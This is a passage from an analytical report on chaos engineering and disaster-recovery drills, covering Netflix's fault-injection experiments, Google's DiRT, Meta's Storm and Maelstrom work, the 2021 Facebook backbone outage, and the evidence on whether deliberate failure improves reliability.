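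These precautions mean that Monocle cannot find weaknesses where there is no evidence that the system will handle the failure. One of its signs of safety is a record of the fallback working in the past. A fallback that has never run has no such record, yet it is among the most likely to be broken. Monocle also gives a score of zero to any dependency used by less than 0.1% of requests, so that dependency never gets an experiment, however important those requests are. Basiri and colleagues accept that someone who knew each service well could safely try more faults than their rules cover.

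### A delay of 900 milliseconds

The most instructive result in the 2019 paper came from slowing a Hystrix command by about 900 milliseconds. Although the service behind it was still answering, the command stopped making many of the calls and gave viewers the fallback instead.

A Hystrix command has a limited number of threads, ten by default, and each can handle one call at a time. If a call normally takes 50 milliseconds, ten threads can handle 200 calls a second. With an extra 900 milliseconds on each call, they can handle only about ten. When every thread is busy, Hystrix rejects further calls and uses the fallback. After enough rejections, it stops attempting calls for a while and returns the fallback for all of them.

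The cause was a timeout much longer than the service needed. Nearly all calls normally finished far sooner, so the engineers shortened the timeout to free the threads without cutting off many good replies. Slow calls did more damage here than failed calls would have, because a call that fails immediately releases its thread. An experiment that only made calls fail would probably have missed the problem.

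Basiri and colleagues report other badly set timeouts, and fallbacks that showed a service to be more essential to the business than its owner had intended. They don't say how many experiments they ran, how many weaknesses these revealed or how many of the alarms were false, and they give no figures on outages. The paper is good evidence that automated experiments can find real faults on live traffic without doing great harm, but it doesn't show how often they find them.

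### What ChAP misses

FIT can produce only one type of error at each place where it injects a fault, but real services fail in several ways. Basiri and colleagues describe an experiment in which they made one service return errors, and the rest of Netflix handled them. In a later incident, none of that service's servers were on the list that other programs use to find them. Callers had no address to try, and the experiment had tested only what happened when they received an error.

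Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, question whether testers should imitate each cause of failure, since a caller can see only an error, a corrupted reply or a delay, whatever happened at the other end. They conjecture that injecting delays alone, at the boundaries between components, would expose most of the bugs in fault-handling code. The 900-millisecond result fits this conjecture well and the missing servers fit it less well, although a single incident can't refute a claim about most bugs. Their argument also concerns calls between running services. According to the 2017 paper, FIT could inject faults only into requests that began on a viewer's device, so engineers couldn't use it to test the calls a service makes while starting up.

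A fault might also affect only a small group of devices, such as one brand of television, which makes it hard to detect. Suppose the control and experimental groups each try to start 10,000 videos, and 50 attempts normally fail in each. If the injected fault stops a rare type of television that accounts for 50 attempts in the experimental group, successful starts there fall from 9,950 to 9,900. Chance alone would typically make the two groups differ by about 140, so nobody would notice the drop.

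Failed starts, however, would double from 50 to 100, when chance would typically account for a difference of only about ten. Error counts would therefore show the problem more clearly, but a single broken device that tries 50 times could also double them. Netflix found these counts so noisy that it had to greatly raise the threshold for automatically stopping an experiment. Including more of the rare devices could have given a clearer result, but the team was reluctant to expose a larger share of their owners to the risk.

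Automation also left people a good deal of work. A member of the chaos team checked each apparent weakness Monocle found before passing it on, because the service teams would stop believing its alarms if they were often false. Basiri and colleagues describe this checking as slow and tedious. Updating FIT was slow too. A new version of the shared libraries could take many months to reach every service, and programs in languages other than Java needed their own libraries.

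### Reasoning backwards from success

Monocle breaks one dependency at a time, but a system with good fallbacks may fail only when two or more components break together. If each of n components can work or fail, there are 2^n combinations. For 100 components, that is about 1.3 × 10^30, far too many to test. Even limiting the tests to exactly four faults leaves 3.9 million combinations, and exactly seven faults leaves 16 billion.

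Until about 2015, Netflix relied on people to choose which failures to test. InfoQ (2016) reports that Kolton Andrus, an engineer there, met with each team, discussed what might go wrong and then ran the tests by hand. While looking for a better method, he found a recording of a talk by Peter Alvaro, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The talk was about lineage-driven fault injection, a method that Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein introduced in *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015).

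The method starts with a correct result. The record of the steps that led to it is called its lineage. A system that tolerates faults must have more than one route to the correct result, so a tester can work out what those routes are and which faults would block them all. Any combination of faults that leaves one complete route open can't prevent the result, so there is no point in testing it.

Alvaro and Andrus, in *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, use the example of a client saving some data on two replicas, A and B, which are servers that each keep a copy. The client sends the data to both at once and then retries by sending it to both again, in case the first message was lost. The data is safe if either replica has it. There are four routes to that result:

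1. Replica A stores the first message.
2. Replica A stores the retry.
3. Replica B stores the first message.
4. Replica B stores the retry.

Let A and B mean that the replica of that name crashes, and M1 and M2 that the first message or the retry gets lost. To lose the data, something must go wrong on every route. With ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", that gives

(A ∨ M1) ∧ (A ∨ M2) ∧ (B ∨ M1) ∧ (B ∨ M2)

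which simplifies to

(A ∧ B) ∨ (M1 ∧ M2)

The data is lost if both replicas crash or if both messages are lost. Four faults make 16 combinations. Nine of these leave a route open, and the other seven each contain at least one of these pairs, so a tester needs only two experiments, one for each pair. For larger systems, a program called a solver finds the smallest combinations that satisfy the formula.

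Suppose the tester blocks both messages and the data still arrives because the client also sends a third. From the record of that run, the tester finds two new routes, one through each replica, and adds them to the formula. The formula now simplifies to (A ∧ B) ∨ (M1 ∧ M2 ∧ M3), so the next attempt must block all three messages. Each experiment either finds a failure or reveals redundancy that rules out other experiments. The tester must still decide which faults the system should survive. A system with two replicas cannot keep its data if it permanently loses both, so that result would not count as a bug.

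Alvaro's first version, a program called Molly, worked on simulations. According to Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, Molly stops when it finds a violation of the rules it was given or has exhausted the possibilities. If it exhausts them, it certifies the program as free of such bugs for the given inputs and for runs up to a set length. Alvaro and Tymon report that Molly also rediscovered a bug in the message-handling system Kafka that the tester Kyle Kingsbury had first found by hand. But Molly could only read programs written in a research language called Dedalus, and Netflix wasn't going to rewrite its services in Dedalus.

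### The trial at Netflix

The Netflix version used the company's traces, which record the services each request passed through. A trace is less detailed than a full lineage and shows only the route the request took. If the ratings service is working, for instance, its fallback doesn't appear. Alvaro and colleagues therefore had the program find the alternatives by causing failures. If a request still succeeded after a failure, the new trace showed what had replaced the failed part.

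They tried it on App Boot, the request that loads the Netflix application and a member's first lists of videos. The program's first experiment broke a cache of ready-made lists. The request still succeeded, because the API called another service, which assembled the lists from several sources. After that, the program would break the cache only in combination with some part of this fallback.

It covered App Boot in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching. Several required a combination of faults. Alvaro and Andrus count about 100 services, while the paper describes dozens of services and hundreds of places where a fault could occur. In an earlier version of the slides from 2016, Alvaro and Andrus counted six critical bugs after the same 200 experiments, so the total seems to have risen as the work continued.

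The slides and the paper both compare the 200 experiments with 2^100 possibilities. That comparison overstates the savings, because nearly all of those combinations break dozens of services at once, and no engineer would consider running them. Testing each fault alone and every pair among 100 services would take 5,050 experiments. Two hundred is about 4% of that, and the method can also find failures that need three or more faults. But the trial included no comparison with random tests or with tests chosen by an experienced engineer. The paper's wording suggests that some of the 11 failures needed only one fault, so testing each service on its own would have found those too.

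Alvaro and colleagues called the results preliminary. Alvaro and Tymon repeated the figure of 11 in 2017, citing the same paper. In 2019 Basiri and Hochstein, who had both taken part in the trial, described Netflix's automated experiments without mentioning the method. Monocle used scores for single dependencies instead. Basiri and Hochstein don't explain the change, so we can't conclude that the method failed, but there is no published sign that it spread through Netflix.

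### What the method has to know

An automated failure experiment needs a way to tell whether a request succeeded. The Netflix team first considered using the status codes in servers' replies, but some replies carried the code for success while the viewer saw an error, so they used reports from viewers' devices instead. Each experiment affected several requests, and the team counted it as finding a bug only if more than 75% of them failed. Some faults also broke the reporting, so the team treated missing reports as failures and investigated them.

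The method also needs to repeat the same request with different faults. This is nearly impossible on a live service, because the data and software keep changing, and repeating someone's request might alter their account. Alvaro and colleagues instead treated two requests as the same if they used the same set of services. But Zuul has to attach the fault before anyone knows which services a request will reach, so the team trained a program on past traces to predict this from details such as the request's address and device type. If the prediction was wrong, a fault planned for one service could be attached to a request that never used it.

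At least in production, the fault-injection tool must be precise enough to affect only chosen requests. The method also assumes that the system behaves the same way each time. If a fallback works once under a given set of faults, the program treats it as always working under those faults. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge this as a shortcoming, because timing in a distributed system varies. A fallback that works nine times in ten could pass its one test, and the program would then rule out the combinations of faults that the fallback seemed to survive.

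For large requests, even finding the combinations takes a long time. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FastFI*, tested a general-purpose solver of the kind earlier tools use on a request with four alternative routes, each using 30 calls to other services. The solver needed more than 164,661 seconds, or nearly two days. Few requests are that large; in a trace from the Chinese company Alibaba, about 4% made more than 30 calls. Tan and colleagues wrote a solver for formulas of this shape. On four test systems, it and their other changes cut the total time for fault injection by 76% on average, compared with the best existing tools.

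A faster solver doesn't reduce the number of combinations to test, though. If the four routes share no calls, there are 30^4, or 810,000, smallest combinations that would block them all, and each needs its own experiment. Alvaro and colleagues had already faced a milder form of this problem at Netflix. They hoped to use records of how often each kind of hardware fails to test the most likely combinations first, but in 2016 that was still future work.

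## Disaster drills at Amazon, Google and Meta

Netflix's experiments mostly test whether software can survive a fault without human help. After a disaster, such as a fire in a data centre, people have to do much of the recovery work. They need to hear about the problem, reach one another, log in to whatever machines are left, find the instructions and get permission to spend money. Any of these steps can stop working without anyone knowing, and a program like ChAP can't test them. Amazon, Google and Meta therefore run disaster drills, in which they shut down real equipment and their staff respond as they would in a disaster.

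### GameDay at Amazon

Jesse Robbins, an Amazon manager who had trained as a firefighter, created the company's drills in the early 2000s and called them GameDay. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report on one of his talks, describes an exercise that builds resilience by injecting faults into critical systems on a large scale. Robbins recalled in 2012 that Amazon's failures had been growing along with its sites. The company could spend whatever it took to make its equipment more reliable, or accept that equipment fails and learn to cope. Its executives soon chose the second option, partly because Amazon had just had a few big outages.

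Company-wide briefings, usually held a few months before a GameDay, announced the scale of the coming disaster, such as the destruction of a whole data centre. Staff didn't know which data centre or exactly when. Robbins expected them to use the time to find and remove as many single points of failure as they could, meaning parts whose loss would stop everything else. On the day, the organisers cut the power to a building without further warning. Teams found out from their monitoring tools or from the usual incident notices, such as one saying that certain servers had stopped responding. For one exercise, Robbins scripted a fire minute by minute and phoned the operations team with updates, posing as building staff.

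Much of the improvement probably came while teams were preparing, before the power went off. But a company with months to prepare will do better than it would on an ordinary day, so such a drill overstates how ready the company normally is.

The exercises still exposed many problems. Some knocked out the monitoring tools that should have reported the damage. Others switched off management systems that the recovery depended on, because those systems were in the same building. Robbins has since seen recoveries fail at other companies because of scale. For example, a company may need to install software on 1,000 new machines at once and find that its installation system wasn't built for that many.

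A drill is useful only if people report what went wrong. John Allspaw, who ran smaller game days at the online marketplace Etsy, used a "substitution test" when reviewing outages there. Reviewers told an uninvolved engineer what the person who caused the outage had known at the time, and asked what he would have done. Almost every time, the engineer said he would have run the same command. Kripa Krishnan, who ran Google's drills, found that the best predictor of whether a department would cooperate was how it had conducted past reviews. Departments that had looked for causes rather than someone to blame were eager to join in, and the others tended to resist.

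### How Google plans and controls a drill

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its live services running, founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme (DiRT) in 2006, starting with role-playing exercises, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes how it grew. At first, each major team whose service the public used had to write a safe test that caused no disruption. Some of these tests were not very useful, but they got teams to take part. The organisers' first large outage took down the servers that held Google's source code and exposed several critical functions that existed nowhere else. Once teams had fixed those, the organisers moved on to a larger disaster. By 2012, Krishnan said, 20 times as many teams were writing tests as five years earlier, and departments such as finance and human resources had joined in.

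Tom Limoncelli, a Google engineer, wrote a fictionalised account of a small test. An organiser phones the engineer on duty and asks him to restore a database from its backup. The backup and the software are fine, but the engineer finds that one command in the written instructions no longer works as described and that the database has outgrown the space set aside for restoring it. Without the exercise, he would have discovered these problems during a real emergency.

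The larger tests break several systems at once. Krishnan recommends that senior engineers from different parts of the company jointly design them, to find weaknesses between teams that rarely work together. The annual exercise runs for three or four days without a break. Staff are told the week or month three or four months ahead, but not the exact time. The worst problems usually appear in the first 24 hours. On the second day, teams mostly run tests on one another. By the end of the third, people are visibly exhausted. The organisers treat this as part of the test, since in a real emergency there may be nobody to take over at the end of a shift.

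Every test needs a review by engineers from several teams and a plan for undoing it. The organisers may first run a new test in an isolated copy of the system, although this may make the result less realistic. A technical team causes the larger outages and watches their effects, while a second team schedules the tests so that they don't interfere with each other. Both teams sit in a command centre, where engineers follow every test in progress and reverse it or repair the damage if something unexpected happens. DiRT therefore relies on people to decide when to stop a test, whereas ChAP stops experiments automatically.

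*Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a set of workshop notes from Grumpy's Garage, lists DiRT's rules. Real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff clearly label their messages about the drill, the drill must not affect the public, and people should otherwise act as they would in a real emergency. The rule about the public is evidently more of an aim, since Krishnan admits that DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue.

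Owners who already know that their service would not survive a test can declare that it has failed and leave it out, much as Monocle leaves out calls with no fallback, but they cannot declare a pass in advance. Krishnan said in Claburn's *Google Vs. Zombies* (2013) that hardly any applications still needed this exemption. That is a useful sign of progress, though it doesn't account for services whose owners wrongly believe they are ready.

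During the exercise, staff report everything they find broken, including procedures. The organisers then spend a couple of weeks sorting the reports, which may number a thousand. Krishnan said that 80% to 85% of the problems could be closed with little effort from her team once the right people knew about them. The remaining 150 to 200 are harder, and some need several departments to agree. She counted a test as a success only when a later repeat went smoothly. In the last exercise before she spoke, teams easily handled some disruptions that had caused serious failures two or three years earlier.

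### The simulated earthquake

DiRT's best-known scenario was an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a nearby data centre that ran many of the company's internal systems and found, as they had expected, that several services had no copy elsewhere. Some teams had tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to workstations at their desks.

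An earthquake that destroyed the data centre would also hit the offices a short distance away, so the organisers disconnected the headquarters too, and the services on the workstations went down with it. Using the workstations as a backup would have looked like a clever solution if only the data centre had been down, and someone testing a list of components might have approved it. The organisers caught the flaw because they had started from a cause and asked what else it would damage.

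The outage also broke authentication systems in ways that many had not expected, locking most teams out of their workstations. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

Offices elsewhere now had to monitor critical services around the clock. They needed the alerts that normally went to Mountain View, but the change to redirect those alerts depended on a system that was down. Another system, which tracked internal approvals, switched to its backup successfully but was useless because the only people who could give the approvals or delegate the job were in Mountain View and out of reach.

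In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. During another call, someone put the line on hold and everyone else heard the hold music, but the organisers had no way to remove that caller.

Another test simulated a long power cut at a data centre, where staff had to buy large amounts of diesel for the generators while the usual approvers were unavailable. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. This solved the immediate problem, but a company can't count on someone at every site being able and willing to do the same.

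### Drills that went wrong

The most instructive accident came from a small test at Google, described in *Emergency Response*. Engineers wanted to know what depended on one test database out of a hundred, so they planned to block access to it alone. Within minutes, reports came in from many other services that people inside and outside Google could not reach key systems. The engineers assumed they were responsible, stopped the exercise at once and tried to reverse the change.

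They had limited the test to 1% of the databases, but the blast radius depends on how many users are affected. They couldn't predict that number without knowing what relied on the database, which was what they were trying to find out. Netflix partly avoids this problem by choosing a percentage of users first and breaking things only for them. That is hard to do when the fault is a missing database or a building without power, because everyone shares the database or the building.

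Krishnan described another accident, in which a drill shut down the building that housed the system Google used to page its engineers. Pages piled up there instead of reaching the right people. When the organisers ended the test, thousands arrived at once, and nobody could tell which were real. A real emergency during that test could have gone unnoticed for some time, despite the rule that real emergencies come first.

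A drill can also put too little strain on a system. Krishnan told Claburn about an attempt to simulate a network losing some of its data. No amount of loss short of a full outage had any noticeable effect, because the organisers had chosen a time of day with almost no traffic. She took this as a sign of resilience, but it is weak evidence of how the same network would cope at a busy hour.

### Storm drills at Facebook

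Facebook, now called Meta, began its disaster drills because of Hurricane Sandy, which put many data centres on the American east coast out of action in 2012, some for a long time. Facebook's two sites in the region survived, but its engineers began to wonder what would have happened if they had lost one. In 2014 the company set up a team called Project Storm, according to AIwire (2016). Sverdlik (2016), in *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers*, reports what Jay Parikh, Facebook's head of engineering and infrastructure, said about the results.

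Parikh admitted the first drills had not gone well, although he said users noticed nothing. When a data centre went down, the traffic moving to the others swung so wildly that a graph of it looked like bad data or a broken control system. Bringing a data centre back took much longer than shutting it down. Facebook wrote a runbook listing every step of both processes, automated what it could and timed each step during each drill. Parikh refused to postpone drills for product launches, because a data centre could also fail during a launch.

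Drills this large can't happen often, and Facebook's software was changing all the time. In *Maelstrom*, Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues (2018) describe how the company came to test part of its disaster plan several times a week. They recall that before these regular tests, the recovery tools were often out of date, which slowed the response to real disasters.

### Draining a data centre in the right order

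The usual response to a failing data centre is to "drain" it, which means sending its work to healthy ones. Engineers have to move the work in the right order. If they move the work of the storage servers, which supply data, before that of the web servers, which answer users, the web servers have to fetch everything from another data centre and users wait longer. When engineers drain a cache, they have to redirect its users before cutting off the messages that mark copies as out of date, or those users may see old data.

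A program called Maelstrom keeps track of this order. Each team writes a runbook for its own service, listing the tasks and specifying which must finish before others can start. Maelstrom combines these runbooks into one plan for the whole data centre and runs tasks at the same time wherever the order allows. The plan for draining all user-facing traffic from one data centre had 79 tasks and 109 dependencies between them.

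A task can also have conditions. To drain a messaging service, for example, Maelstrom first sends new conversations elsewhere. It waits until the number still open falls below a set limit, then closes the rest, which forces those users to reconnect to another data centre. Maelstrom moves most traffic in steps and checks the health of the other data centres after each one, so that it can slow down if they have problems. If a task takes unusually long, Maelstrom stops and alerts an engineer, which happens about once in several dozen tests.

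Facebook runs two main kinds of test with it. A drain test moves users and internal work out of one data centre, which stays switched on. Facebook runs several drain tests a week, each covering hundreds of services, and chooses the data centre that has gone longest without one. It schedules them at different times of day, including the peak, which Netflix's office-hours experiments miss.

A storm test, run once a quarter, also stops data copying and blocks the data centre's network connections, so nothing outside can reach it. Only a storm test would expose a service elsewhere that has an unnoticed dependency on the tested data centre. Drain tests and Netflix's Chaos Kong exercises can miss it because they leave the site running.

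The first drain tests took more than ten hours, although they covered only the web servers, and they caused problems with the service. By 2018 Facebook could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in less than 40 minutes. Veeraraghavan and colleagues give timings from a real disaster in which the company drained an entire data centre and later restored it. They estimate how much longer the work would have taken one service at a time, and the last column converts their ratios into hours:

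| Stage | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Drain web traffic | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drain all user-facing traffic | 40 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Drain everything | 110 minutes | 11.6 hours |
| Restore web traffic | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restore internal traffic | 1.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Restore everything | 2 hours | 11.2 hours |

Restoring web traffic to a data centre takes five times as long as draining it. Many other data centres share the drained load, but the restored one has to take it all back by itself, and its caches are empty at first.

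Restoring service can also go wrong. In one drain test, engineers brought web traffic back after 55 minutes without realising that it depended on a storage or processing service that was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and stopped only when someone restored that service, more than five hours later. The team then added the dependency to the runbook. After a real network fault, a storage system that had been cut off copied data at more than ten times its usual rate to catch up. This filled the network and blocked other services' data. Facebook has since limited how much of the network each service may use.

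Veeraraghavan and colleagues say that Maelstrom has helped with more than 100 real disasters in over four years, including software failures. In one, a changed setting crashed every copy of a search program in one data centre. Engineers detected the problem in two minutes and drained the traffic in seven more, but finding the cause took another 20 minutes after detection. According to the paper, draining cut the harm by about 60%, which roughly matches the reduction from 22 minutes to nine. This comparison assumes that engineers could have fixed the program as soon as they found the cause, so the real saving was probably larger.

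All this assumes that a disaster will affect only a fraction of Facebook's infrastructure, because the rest has to take over the traffic. Veeraraghavan and colleagues state this assumption openly. They defend it by pointing out that hurricanes and earthquakes are local, and that Facebook installs new software in one place at a time so that it can contain a bad version. They also say that a single cut cable almost never disconnects a data centre, but they don't discuss a failure that disconnects all of them.

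### 4 October 2021

That is what happened three years later. When someone opens Facebook, the request goes to a small facility nearby, which passes it to a large data centre over the backbone, the company's own worldwide fibre-optic network. Facebook (2021) published an account the next day, from which one can reconstruct the outage:

1. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command intended to find out how much backbone capacity was available. Instead, it took down every connection in the backbone.
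2. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.
3. The data centres lost contact with one another and with the internet.
4. The small facilities also held Facebook's name servers, which translate a web name into the numerical address of a machine. A name server that can't reach the data centres assumes that its own connection is faulty, so it withdraws the routes that tell the rest of the internet how to find it. Every name server now did this.
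5. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them. Many of the internal tools that engineers use to investigate an outage needed those servers too, so they also stopped working.
6. Engineers could not connect to the data centres remotely. Both the normal network and the separate one kept for emergencies were down.
7. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings. Security made it slow to get in, and once inside, they found equipment designed to be hard to alter even for someone standing next to it.
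8. They confirmed the cause, restored the backbone and began to bring the services back.

The outage lasted about six hours, according to Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

Withdrawing the routes is a sensible precaution when one facility loses its connection, because users then go to another. It did harm here because every facility followed the same rule at once, leaving users with nowhere else to go. Leaving the routes in place would not have brought Facebook back, since the facilities still could not reach the data centres, but engineers might have kept some of their tools. Like Maelstrom, the rule relied on most of the network still working.

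The bug in the audit tool was a latent fault in a safeguard. Engineers could test such a tool by giving it dangerous commands on equipment that carries no traffic and checking whether it blocks them. It is impossible to say whether that would have caught the bug, because Facebook has never identified the command, the tool or the bug. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add.

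### What the drills had prepared Facebook for

The drills helped with the last step, switching the services back on. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts. Restoring everything at once could have endangered anything from the electrical systems to the caches, and a rush of returning users could have caused new crashes. Engineers had restarted whole regions in Storm drills, so they knew how to raise the load gradually. Facebook says that the services came back fairly quickly and without further systemwide failures. Nobody can check how much of that was due to practice, but the claim is believable because the company credits the drills only with the part of the recovery that its engineers had rehearsed.

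Facebook also says that it had never run a Storm drill that simulated losing the backbone. A full rehearsal would have caused an outage, because without the backbone there would be no healthy region to serve users. But engineers could have run smaller exercises, such as cutting off one site and trying to reach it through the emergency network, timing how long it took to get someone into a locked building and working on a router, or having a team investigate a fault without the name servers. Google's earthquake drill had already shown that a disaster can lock engineers out of their own tools. Facebook may have tried some of these exercises, but if it did, they did not prevent the delays it described.

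In most drills, somebody knows what is wrong. Google's command centre has a list of the tests in progress and a plan for undoing each one, which makes the drills reasonably safe. In October 2021, Meta's engineers had to work out what had happened with most of their diagnostic tools down, and they could confirm the cause only from inside the buildings. Soon after Amazon's large outage in April 2011, Allspaw wrote on his blog, Kitchen Soap, that game days were useful for building confidence but did not put people under the mental strain of an unfamiliar failure. He asked whether a more general kind of drill could train them for that.

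Real disasters have also exposed problems that organisers had left out of their drills. When Hurricane Sandy struck, Google's equipment held up well, but some employees had flooded homes, no electricity or family emergencies. Others could not find the contact details they needed, and their questions overwhelmed the incident managers. After Sandy had exposed this problem, the organisers included it in a later drill by bombarding the incident managers with similar messages, such as requests to pay for expensive flights home. Krishnan told Claburn that the managers coped well, which surprised her.

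### Rehearsing the restart

Since 2021 Meta has published more about recovering systems when the recovery tools are also down. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a near miss involving Twine, the program that starts and stops services on Meta's machines. Twine's scheduler needed a database that, by mistake, the scheduler also managed. A faulty update made the scheduler stop services that should have been running, including the database, and this disabled the scheduler itself. Engineers could not install the corrected version in the normal way, because the scheduler would have had to start it.

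Meta had released the update in only one data centre, so engineers drained that centre, and most users saw only a short interruption. The engineers then used emergency tools to start the scheduler by hand with the bad code switched off. Lopreiato and colleagues believe the incident would have been much worse if they had not built and tested those tools beforehand. Automatic checks had kept the tools working, but engineers rarely used them, so Meta now makes its teams practise with the tools regularly. A talk description from Meta dates what seems to be the same incident to March 2025.

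Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes the company's most ambitious drill so far. Meta cuts the power to an entire region, a group of data-centre buildings that share power and network connections, without taking any protective steps first. A typical region is 50 to 60 times the size of the units Meta had previously tested this way. Engineers wait about as long as they would need to react to a real incident before they start to drain the region.

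They decided beforehand to accept brief errors, a limited number of broken server racks and somewhat outdated routing information, but not lost data, permanent damage to buildings or lasting effects on other regions. They started with regions not yet in service and copies of real ones, then cut the power to their newest and smallest live regions, and finally to large ones.

The work exposed another system that disabled itself. When a region loses power, Twine signals its services to shut down. The signal also shut down parts of Twine needed to carry out the shutdown, which left some services stranded. Meta solved this by letting those parts ignore the signal.

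So far these drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta plans to move on to regions that are serving live users. In 2021 it said it would look for ways to simulate the loss of the backbone. Cutting power to one region doesn't simulate this, because Meta's other regions and the network between them keep running.

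## Does deliberate failure make systems more reliable?

The case for causing failures on purpose rests on four claims: experiments find weaknesses, engineers fix them, outages become rarer or shorter as a result, and the benefit exceeds the cost. A company could run excellent experiments and still gain little if nobody fixed the weaknesses they found, or if most of its outages had other causes. The evidence that experiments find weaknesses is good, but the evidence that companies fix them is patchier. The evidence that outages become rarer or shorter is weak, and the published cost calculations depend mainly on assumptions.

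### Finding weaknesses and fixing them

Netflix, Google and Meta have all described, in convincing detail, particular faults that their experiments exposed. Researchers testing other people's software have found more. In *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020), Zhang, Morin and colleagues tested an email server and a file-downloading program with a tool called Phoebe. It causes errors in system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The researchers first recorded the programs running normally, during which 84 million calls failed. They then used Phoebe to cause the same kinds of error more often, and found important weaknesses in how both programs handled them.

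It is hard to judge the value of a list of weaknesses found through chaos engineering. Some might never have caused an outage, and engineers might have found many of them with less effort by using the simple tests of error-handling code that Yuan and colleagues recommend. The list should be compared with what the same engineers could find in the same time by reviewing designs or writing tests.

The most specific evidence on whether organisations fix the weaknesses they find comes from Google, where Krishnan's team could easily get most problems from a drill closed and repeated the tests to check. But Google takes its drills unusually seriously. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey of almost 1,000 people by a research group at Google, covers a wider range of organisations. Those that drew up and carried out a list of fixes after their recovery exercises were 1.4 times as likely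 to be in DORA's "elite" group. This suggests that well-run organisations act on what they learn, but it doesn't show what share of weaknesses organisations fix.

A company could easily find out whether deliberate failure makes its own systems more reliable. Steadybit, which sells chaos engineering tools, advises customers in its guide *Is Chaos Engineering Worth It?* to record which risks they have found, which they have fixed and how much of the system their experiments cover. Those records would not show that outages had fallen, because a team can fix many weaknesses that would never have caused an outage.

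### What the surveys measured

The outage figures that vendors quote come from surveys. Gremlin, another seller of chaos engineering tools, was co-founded in 2016 by Kolton Andrus, who had worked on Netflix's experiments. Its *State of Chaos Engineering* (2021) combined more than 400 survey responses with data from Gremlin's own product. It reported that teams which frequently ran experiments had availability above 99.9%, a level that allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The respondents supplied the availability figures themselves, and people who answer a survey on chaos engineering are probably more enthusiastic about it than most engineers.

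Teams with high availability also did other things to keep their systems running. According to InfoQ's *Gremlin Releases State of Chaos Engineering 2021 Report*, 77% of teams with availability above 99.9% used load balancers, 65% added servers automatically as demand grew, 61% kept backups and 51% released new software in stages. Any of these could account for the difference. Company size could also explain it, because large companies can afford more spare equipment and are more likely to have run experiments. 54% of organisations with fewer than 100 employees had never run one, compared with 34.5% of those with more than 10,000. High availability might even lead teams to experiment, since a team with few outages has more time for it.

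Gremlin's report is also inconsistent. It gives the share of respondents who experiment in production as both 34% and 30%. It says regular experiments lead to higher availability than occasional ones, but also that teams with availability above 99.9% ran more occasional experiments. Its most striking number is a forecast, not evidence of results by 2021. The consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2023, 80% of organisations using the practice as part of reliability engineering would cut their average repair time by 90%.

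DORA sold no chaos engineering tools and asked more precise questions. It sorted teams into four groups according to how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly they restored service and how many changes caused trouble. The table gives the share of each group whose organisation carried out each kind of test:

| Kind of test | Low | Medium | High | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
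| Discussion exercise, no real systems | 35% | 26% | 27% | 30% |
| Failover of infrastructure, including data centres | 27% | 43% | 34% | 38% |
| Failover of an application | 25% | 46% | 41% | 49% |
| Disrupting a realistic test system | 18% | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| Disrupting production | 18% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| Automated, regular disruption of production | 9% | 8% | 7% | 9% |

Elite teams were about twice as likely as low performers to practise switching an application to a backup (failover). The two kinds of test closest to chaos engineering, at the bottom of the table, don't follow that pattern. Automated disruption was equally common in the best and worst groups, and low performers reported disrupting production the most, at 18%. I would not read much into that figure, because only about 12% of teams were low performers, so it represents perhaps 20 people. Still, DORA's data mostly support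 ordinary failover tests rather than production experiments.

DORA also reports that organisations that test their disaster recovery are more likely to have high availability, but it doesn't say how much more likely. It measures availability by how well teams set availability targets, track their performance and learn from outages, rather than by uptime. Teams that do these things well will probably run drills too, so drills would be correlated with high availability scores even if the drills prevented no outages.

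### What researchers have evaluated

Academic work does not seem to offer much better evidence. *A Multi-Vocal Literature Review* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) examined 96 sources published between January 2016 and April 2024, about half academic and half from practitioners. The most common type proposed a new tool or technique, typically without fully testing whether it worked in practice.

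The review lists eight metrics that these sources use, including response time, error rate and the average time between failures. Engineers usually compare the system during an experiment with the same system running normally. In one example, shutting down some machines raised the response time from 18 to 27 milliseconds. In another, the error rate rose from 0.5% to 5%. These comparisons measure how much the injected fault degraded the system, which engineers need to know when deciding what to fix. To learn whether the practice prevents outages, they would have to follow the system for months afterwards and compare it with a similar system that had no experiments.

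Practitioners' own writing has a different problem, which is that much of it comes from vendors. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 blog posts and similar sources to find out which ideas practitioners consider important, and 32 of them came from vendors' websites. The study deliberately included companies that sell the tools. That was reasonable for a study of ideas, but it means that someone searching the web for results will mostly read vendors' accounts. These can be true, but they are unlikely to include a customer who ran experiments for a year and saw no change.

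### Do the injected faults resemble real ones?

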